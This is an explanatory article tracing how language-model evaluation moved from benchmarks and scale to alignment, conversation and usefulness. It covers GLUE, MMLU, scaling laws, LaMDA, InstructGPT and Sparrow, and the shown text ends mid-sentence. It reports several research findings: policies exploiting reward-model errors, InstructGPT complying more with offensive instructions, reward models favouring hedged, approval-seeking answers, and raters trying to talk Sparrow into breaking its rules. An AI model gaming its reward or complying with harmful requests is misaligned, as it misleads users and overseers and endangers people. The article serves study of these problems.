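# How ChatGPT changed what counts as success in AI: from benchmarks and scale to alignment, conversation and usefulness

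## How was progress in language models judged before ChatGPT?

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is a conversational AI system that responds to questions and requests typed in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a system that learns to predict text and can therefore generate it. Until 2022, researchers judged such models mainly by their size and their scores on standard tests. After ChatGPT appeared, developers, researchers, users and governments also asked whether a model does what people want, converses well, behaves safely and helps with real tasks. Some of these concerns, and the practice of training models on human feedback, predate ChatGPT, and size and test scores still matter a great deal in 2026.

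A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numerical values that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. GPT-3, OpenAI's influential 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model processes a huge collection of text that includes all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites. Nobody has to label this text by hand, because the text itself supplies the correct next token.

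Until about 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task. GPT-3 was large enough to do many tasks competitively after seeing only a few worked examples in its input. Researchers could measure a model like this directly, by how well it predicted unfamiliar text, or use benchmarks to test it on tasks.

### How shared tests became the norm

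A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of benchmarking, describes four parts: a task, such as naming the handwritten digit in a small image; a fixed dataset, split into training and evaluation portions; a metric, often the percentage of correct answers, that scores the model's outputs; and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

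Developers keep the evaluation examples out of training because a model can memorise the examples it trains on. If the evaluation examples are independent of the model, drawn at random from the same source as future examples, and numerous enough, the score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new examples of the same task. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a researcher who interprets a high score as progress in "understanding language" needs further assumptions and has to give evidence for them.

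US defence funding did much to establish the habit of settling arguments by such tests, as Koch and Peterson (2024) trace through interviews and archives in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. Even in the 1980s its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they were paying for. According to a history commissioned by DARPA, they judged it by the speaker's body language and nervousness, and by the reactions of other grant holders in the room.

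Speech recognition had a particularly poor reputation with funders. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for it, proposed a contest. Teams would build systems to transcribe new recordings, the system with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a statistical model that learned from data, the kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won clearly against a larger field a year later.

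In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) give Fred Jelinek of IBM part of the credit for the new method. They write that it let researchers who had been getting results twice a year test an idea every hour. Contests of this kind spread to translation, information retrieval and computer vision. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score eventually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to be accepted at the main machine learning venues, though a record alone was not always enough.

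### From GLUE to BIG-bench

The leading benchmark for language models in the late 2010s was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks drawn from existing datasets. Models had to judge, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was positive or negative, and, in several tasks, whether one sentence followed from another. Developers uploaded their model's answers to a website, which scored each task and averaged the nine results into one leaderboard score.

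The average score on GLUE was 70.0 at launch. To find out how much room was left for improvement, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 examples for each task. These non-experts averaged 87.1, while the best model had reached 83.9 by May 2019. By early July, only about fifteen months after GLUE appeared, the record was 88.4, above the human average.

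*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that models had passed the human score on GLUE and offered a replacement benchmark. But the models still did much worse than people on a separate set of hand-made sentence pairs that came with GLUE and tested particular difficulties, such as negation and quantifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guesswork, people scored 0.80 on these pairs and the models 0.42.

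SuperGLUE had eight harder tasks, and at launch the best baseline was nearly 20 points behind people. One task gives a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. People kept their lead for about nineteen months, until 29 December 2020, when Microsoft's DeBERTa, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.9 against 89.8 for people.

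The task-by-task results in *DeBERTa* (2020) show that the model still trailed people on five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Its overall lead came from one reading comprehension task on which the human scores were low. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, warned readers about this and added that SuperGLUE, too, might soon need replacing.

Both tests became saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling, and to one another, that it no longer separates them reliably. They found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks, so the problem has continued long after GLUE.

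To Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the near-human scores suggested that the tests were missing something, since models were still well short of people at understanding language as a whole. Their own benchmark, MMLU, moved from linguistic puzzles to school and professional knowledge. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, which students collected from free sources online. An easy item asks how many numbers there are in the list that runs from 25 to 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. (The answer is 76, because both ends count.)

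The model receives up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". The researchers take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its choice, so it does not have to write a reply.

Random guessing on MMLU, a test made up of four-option multiple-choice questions, yields a score of about 25%. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 stayed near that level, while the largest reached 43.9%. Crowdworkers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on real exam statistics and partly on educated guesses. Extra training could also improve scores. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training in answering questions, scored 48.9%, beating the largest GPT-3, which was sixteen times its size.

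Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because they were easy to score. They knew of proposals to test what models write, but generated text is hard to grade and had no standard metric. SuperGLUE had also excluded text-generation tasks whose automatic metrics tracked human judgement poorly. A model's place in either ranking therefore did not depend on whether it could explain something clearly or cope with a follow-up question.

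BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark of 2022, was an attempt to avoid saturation by covering a wide range of tasks. It had 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, on subjects from physics and social bias to film recommendations, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that its organisers let anyone submit new tasks because they wanted to escape a cycle in which researchers set a challenge, solve it and replace it. The best models at first averaged under 20 on a scale where human experts should come close to 100, but OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, later matched or beat people on 17 of 23 tasks selected for their difficulty.

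### Scaling laws and the race for parameters

From benchmark scores researchers could see which model was ahead. In 2020 they also acquired something like a recipe for getting ahead. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each. The loss measures how badly a model predicts. For every token in a text that the model has not seen, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and then averages the results. Lower is better. The losses fell along a simple curve:

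L(N) = (Nc/N)^a

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and word positions. Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13, and a is about 0.076. The formula applies when the model has ample data and trains until it stops improving.

The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and about 1.99 for one with ten billion. This increase in size raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from about 9% to about 14%. Ten times the parameters always cuts the loss by about 16%, because the constant cancels out and leaves a factor of 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

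These returns were slow but dependable, and a laboratory could estimate them before paying for a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of training text and the amount of computation, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, meaning its depth or width, hardly mattered within a wide range. The law could not predict benchmark scores. GPT-3's accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance through several increases in model size and then jumped.

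Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. Within two years the largest models of the standard design had passed 500 billion parameters, while training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

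Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that the advice was wrong. Working at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, they trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters on varying amounts of text. One of their three methods was to fit a formula in which the loss depends on parameters N and training tokens D together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

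E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A developer who increases only N soon gains little, because the third term doesn't shrink. All three methods led to the recommendation that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

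Part of the earlier error came from how the learning rate was handled. This rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers gradually lower it during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and used the losses partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. But a run that stops before its learning rate has come down does worse than a run planned for that length. Shorter training therefore looked less effective than it is, which distorted the estimated trade-off between the amount of training text and model size. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

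Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their recommendation by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
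| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Gopher and Chinchilla each required between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% against 54.4% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench. Its MMLU score already exceeded the 63.4% that a panel of 73 forecasters expected from the best model of June 2023. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two large runs to compare, but Chinchilla's lead was wide and held across nearly every kind of test they tried.

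After this, parameter count alone was a weak guide to how good a model was. But the case for scale in the wider sense grew stronger, because the corrected recipe still required ever more computation and now required far more text as well.

### Criticism before ChatGPT

Doubts about both measures were common well before November 2022. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky objected in 2020 that leaderboards leave out much of what makes a model useful in practice. *Position* (2026), a critique of benchmark culture, still cites them for the point that standard evaluations ignore factors such as energy use and fairness. GLUE's website, for example, ranked systems only by average score, so a model that beat the leader by a tenth of a point would take first place even if it needed ten times the hardware.

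Others doubted that benchmarks measured the abilities they were said to measure, a property that specialists in testing call construct validity. Samuel Bowman, who had helped to build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, wrote with George Dahl in 2021 that they knew of "no simple test" for whether a benchmark is a valid measure of ability. Raji and colleagues quote this remark in a paper whose title refers to a children's book. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world and finds rooms such as "The Carrot Room". They argue that benchmarks of "general" ability are put together in much the same way. DARPA's contests had tested narrow practical jobs, such as transcribing speech, so one could check whether the test resembled the job. There is no comparable job against which to check a test of "language understanding", and the makers of these tests used the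 datasets they had to hand instead of working from a theory of what understanding consists of.

The benchmark papers largely support this. GLUE built none of its datasets from scratch. SuperGLUE chose its tasks from about 30 proposals, partly by licence and by difficulty for current models, and MMLU took its questions from whatever practice exams were free online. Even so, the scores cannot have been mere artefacts of the selection. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks, which would be surprising if each test measured only its own quirks. Raji and colleagues object to calling such benchmarks "general", but do not deny that they are useful.

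In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big. Hoffmann and colleagues cite that work for the risk that large models produce offensive language, spread social biases and leak private information. Their own results give the worry some support. They generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and rated them with an automatic classifier, as DeepMind had done for Gopher. The average toxicity score was practically the same, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, so Chinchilla's much better prediction of text had not made its language less toxic.

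Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking contributed to the success of large models, because it favoured methods that improve with size. The safest way for researchers to get a record score was to improve the current record holder slightly, and with neural networks the most reliable improvement was to add data and computation. The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest on the ImageNet dataset by a wide margin. Its design was close to one from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. In Koch and Peterson's publication counts, which cover 1993 to 2018, work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat. The rival methods had strengths, such as being easier to interpret or needing less data, that did not count towards benchmark scores.

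The publication counts cannot establish how much benchmarks contributed to this. Graphics processors and large datasets arrived at the same time and suited neural networks better than any other method, as Koch and Peterson acknowledge, and technology companies had the money to exploit both. Benchmarks can also overturn a dominant method, as one did in 1987. The argument is more defensible for the period once scaling had begun to work, when researchers whose success depended on record scores had little reason to try other approaches.

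Many researchers were unhappy with how progress was judged. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked respondents for their own views and to estimate how many colleagues shared them.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
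|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

The gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought nearly half of their colleagues believed scale was a complete solution, but fewer than one in five did. A person could reject such an extreme statement and still expect a great deal from larger models. The sample was also limited to 327 people, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were heavily over-represented, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. But the 88 to 12 margin on benchmarks is wide enough to hold even if the sample was considerably biased. Five months before ChatGPT, model size and benchmark scores shaped what researchers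 did much more than what they believed in. A third of respondents, the largest group, said the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from better formulation of problems and design of tasks. They had expected their colleagues to choose more hardware and data.

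## Was the change under way before ChatGPT?

Some laboratories had already begun to act on these doubts. Between January 2020 and November 2022, researchers at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Stanford published ways of scoring how well a model converses, how much it helps and how often its answers are harmful or unfounded. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI also switched its customers to models it had trained on people's judgements of the models' answers.

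### Scoring a conversation

Conversation has no answer key, since many replies to the same remark can be equally good. At Google, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked crowdworkers whether each of a chatbot's replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit many other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer passes both tests. The chatbot's score is the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies.

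To show why they needed both questions, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT led on the combined score, 51% to 35%.

Google's chatbot Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with it about anything they liked for at least 14 turns. Meena scored 79% for how sensible and specific its replies were, 23 points above the existing chatbots in the study and 7 points below people talking to each other. These judgements were rough. In tests on fixed conversations, raters agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% on whether it was specific.

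Even so, the conversation score closely followed perplexity, an automatic measure that is another way of expressing the loss. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the score across versions of Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a chatbot could reach the human level just by getting better at predicting text. So in early 2020, the way to improve on this new measure of success still seemed to be to build larger models with lower losses.

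Google's next conversational model, LaMDA, weakened that conclusion. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described it in *LaMDA* (January 2022). It had up to 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. Models had improved enough that the two original questions missed important differences. For example, a chatbot asked how to throw a ball could reply that you pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but not useful. The researchers added a third question, whether the reply was interesting, meaning that it was likely to catch someone's attention or was unexpected, witty or insightful. LaMDA's quality score was the average of the three results.

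They scored safety separately, because a charming reply can still be dangerous. A reply counted as safe if, for each item on a list of safety objectives, at least two of three crowdworkers found no violation. The objectives covered problems such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and the test conversations included deliberate attempts to provoke the model. They also scored groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, this is the percentage whose claims an authoritative source supports. A grounded reply can still be wrong if the source is wrong, but the user can check it.

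Thoppilan and colleagues then compared models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Larger pretrained models conversed better and gave somewhat better-grounded answers, but were hardly any safer. The researchers had expected this, since pretraining only teaches a model to imitate its training text, which contains both safe and unsafe examples.

Fine-tuning did much more for safety. Crowdworkers rated thousands of conversations, and LaMDA learned to predict their ratings. It could then generate several replies, discard any with a low predicted safety score and choose the best of the rest, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness. It also learned to look things up. In an exchange about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft reply included the claim that she had inspired Joan Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches,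 the model replaced this with a statement that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and included a link.

The fully fine-tuned LaMDA scored 73.2% on groundedness, well below crowdworkers who had the same search tools. It scored higher than the crowdworkers on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues admit that this was a weak standard because nobody had trained or paid them to be interesting.

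### Helpful, honest and harmless

Google's scores measured the qualities of a good conversation partner, while Anthropic, which later developed the Claude models, wanted to build a general assistant. In December 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Most earlier work on alignment, the degree to which a system acts as intended, had been theoretical or had concerned very specialised systems.

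Askell and colleagues define a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task concisely, asks for any details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. They acknowledge that all three criteria are partly subjective. The criteria can also conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful.

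To measure them, they wrote about 200 test items, each with a query, a better answer and a worse one, and checked which answer the model favoured. They also had contractors converse with two models at once and pick the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. They used about 6,000 of these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests.

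The models in these contests had no special training, only a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt alone helped large models do better on the 200 items and produce less toxic language. Without it, toxicity rose with model size. The models did best on the honesty items, which Askell and colleagues found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up when people questioned them. Picking the more honest of two prepared answers is evidently easier than being honest in conversation.

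The Elo ratings rose steadily with model size from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly moved between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally good. They blamed the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. If they were right, a preference score can stop rising because judges no longer notice improvements, which is a different kind of ceiling from the one on GLUE.

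OpenAI and DeepMind both adopted the three criteria within a year but changed the second, honesty. Testing for honesty would mean comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which nobody could observe. OpenAI instead measured whether statements were true, and DeepMind replaced "honest" with "correct".

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is often different from doing what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers gave it a short program and asked what one of the variables was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no explanation. That is a plausible continuation, since many web pages contain quizzes. It did answer the question on about half of its attempts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

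Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. Researchers had already developed it for simulated robots and Atari games by 2017, and OpenAI had used it in 2020 to improve summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to almost anything a customer might type.

OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors through two outside firms, after testing how well candidates recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Most of the prompts came from customers, who had typed them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI had warned them there that it might use their prompts for training. The contractors had to write the first prompts themselves, because GPT-3's users rarely gave it plain instructions. The researchers trained models with 1.3,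 6 and 175 billion parameters, all using GPT-3's design.

Training began with demonstrations, which were the contractors' examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The models learned to imitate these examples, and the paper calls the result the supervised model.

Contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

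The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. It is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. For a prompt x and an answer y, it gives a score r(x, y). Suppose that a contractor preferred answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser). The reward model's loss on that pair is:

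loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) converts the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose y_w. If both answers have the same score, the estimate is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores two points higher, the estimate is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the winner scores two points lower, the estimate is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss over all the pairs. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, Ouyang and colleagues could set the zero point anywhere, and they chose the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

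The last stage needed no further human labels. The supervised model received about 31,000 customer prompts and wrote answers, which the reward model scored. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model's parameters so that answers with high scores became more likely. In full, the training maximised this quantity:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

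E stands for an average. π_RL(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the supervised model gave it. The β term penalizes the model for drifting away from the supervised model. The researchers set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was loses about 0.14 from its reward, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, and without this penalty a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Contractors gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with one 100 times as strong.

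In the term with γ, z is a passage from GPT-3's original pretraining text. This term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, so that it doesn't lose old abilities while it learns to write answers the contractors prefer.

All this took little computation by the standards of the field. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, whereas pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second). OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little extra training could teach it few new ones. On 27 January 2022 the InstructGPT models became the default for OpenAI's customers, after a year as an optional trial. AIwire (2022), a trade publication, covered the change the same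 day.

### What people preferred, and what they did not get

In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Some of this advantage came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of following instructions well, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%.

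Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had the helpful examples. By this measure, a modest amount of human feedback helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, it was more cost-effective to spend more on aligning existing models than to train larger ones.

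InstructGPT was also more reliable in ways customers would notice. It obeyed explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the user's text, such as summaries, GPT-3 invented something in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. The gain in general truthfulness is less clear. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while its detailed results describe the improvement as small but significant. Two of the test's creators had pointed out that its automatic scoring exaggerated the gains.

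The models' output became only slightly less toxic, and only when the instructions asked for this. The researchers had the 175-billion-parameter models continue passages, some of them offensive, under different instructions, and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier.

| Instruction to the model | Toxicity, GPT-3 | Toxicity, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
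| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was better at following harmful instructions as well as harmless ones, which made it more dangerous when users wanted something bad. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps its greatest limitation. It resulted partly from their priorities, since they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truth and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They left the question of when a model should refuse for later work.

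Social bias did not improve from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. One test compares the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence, such as one in which a mechanic told a customer that "he" had finished the repair and one with "she". An unbiased model would give both the same probability. The gap was no smaller for InstructGPT than for GPT-3, and instructing InstructGPT to be respectful widened it.

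InstructGPT still made elementary mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from unnamed experts. It also replied that nobody could predict what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin. The researchers suspected they had caused this second kind of failure by telling contractors to reward humility. The reward model had apparently learned to score hedged answers highly because people preferred them, an early case of a problem that grew as developers relied more on users' approval.

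### The alignment tax

Making a model behave as intended, for example by following instructions, can worsen its performance on other tasks. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues had found that their long prompt hurt small models on programming tests, but that models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with it. InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning, which, unlike a prompt, changes a model's parameters, and at first its performance on other tasks fell considerably.

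The table gives scores out of 100 on five public tests whose prompts included a few worked examples. "Mix" means the pretraining text that the researchers added to the last stage of training.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B, no mix | InstructGPT, 175B, with mix | InstructGPT, 1.3B, with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
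| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 | 64.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (reasoning about figures in a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

Without the mix, the large model lost nearly 18 points on SQuAD and over 13 on translation. The mix recovered most of this loss without making contractors like the answers any less. A stronger drift penalty worked less well because it limited how much the answers improved and never fully restored the test scores. Even with the mix, some loss remained. With no worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3.

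Ouyang and colleagues worried about the alignment tax because developers have an incentive to use unaligned models if aligned ones are worse at things people care about. Their decision to test for it shows that benchmarks still mattered. OpenAI assured customers in its announcement that it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's academic test results.

The last column shows that on every one of these tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored at least 11 points below the GPT-3 model it beat in contractors' preferences. It was worse at recalling facts, translating and working out what a passage meant. The contractors' votes show only that people preferred its answers on the kind of prompt OpenAI's customers sent. Many of those prompts asked for something like a short story about a bear on a beach, where a model that makes a decent attempt will beat a more capable one that strays from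 the request.

How far those prompts differed from academic tests became clear when contractors sorted them by purpose.

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

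Classification and question answering, which dominate the benchmarks because a computer can mark them, made up about 18% of the use of OpenAI's models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming, which GLUE and MMLU did not test, made up about 57%. Chat, the format that later made ChatGPT famous, accounted for only one prompt in twelve.

To see whether this mattered for training, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. InstructGPT had an advantage because it was trained on prompts from the same source as the test, and the other two models were not. But the researchers were making nearly the same point, that academic datasets are poor preparation for what customers ask.

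### Whose preferences?

The human feedback came from a small group of contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Over 96% of the training data was in English. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most of the comparisons. When several people judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time.

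The contractors also had to infer what each customer wanted from a prompt, without knowing who had written it or why. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, so the company's preferences entered the data too. For most of the project, the customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks.

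Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge all this and do not claim to have captured human values in general. They did check whether the model had merely learned its own trainers' tastes. A new group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the trainers did. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. These results suggest that the model had not just learned individual trainers' quirks, but they are weaker evidence about the wider public because the new contractors came from the same firms.

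### Rules, evidence and more than one score

A single vote for the better answer combines accuracy, tone, safety and whatever else the voter notices. In September 2022 DeepMind tried to separate these. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a conversational model for answering factual questions, built on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Sparrow had 23 rules in plain language, such as not to make threats, claim to have feelings or offer financial advice.

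In one task, raters chose the best of several replies, as at OpenAI. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and reported whether they had succeeded. Each task produced data for its own kind of reward model, and reinforcement learning used the sum of the scores. Naming a specific rule mattered because few raters thought of asking for financial advice when they had only a general instruction to provoke harmful statements, even though it was on a list in front of them.

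Sparrow could also search Google and show the passage it based its answer on, so raters could judge a claim without doing their own research. When it gave evidence, they found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of Chinchilla that had only a prompt and always had to search. As with LaMDA, an answer could be supported by its source and still be false. Some of the researchers checked 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true, but they warned that anyone looking for errors would find them easily.

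People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues reported this figure alongside how often raters preferred Sparrow's replies, because either measure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. For example, a model that refused every question would break no rules but wouldn't be useful. Sparrow did better than the prompted models on both measures.

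The average does not show that training failed to reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, in several cases to spare the raters distress, and the model often found convincing web pages to support its medical answers. They also found that a model can follow every rule in each reply and still become more biased across its answers as a whole, which nobody can detect by judging one conversation at a time.

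Projects like these each used their own tests, which made models from different laboratories hard to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reported that 30 prominent models had previously been tested on an average of only 17.9% of its 16 core tasks. The original papers for one Google model and one Anthropic model shared no test datasets. The Stanford researchers ran the models under the same conditions and raised the average to 96%. They published the results in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release.

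Their benchmark, HELM, applies seven kinds of measurement to each task wherever possible:

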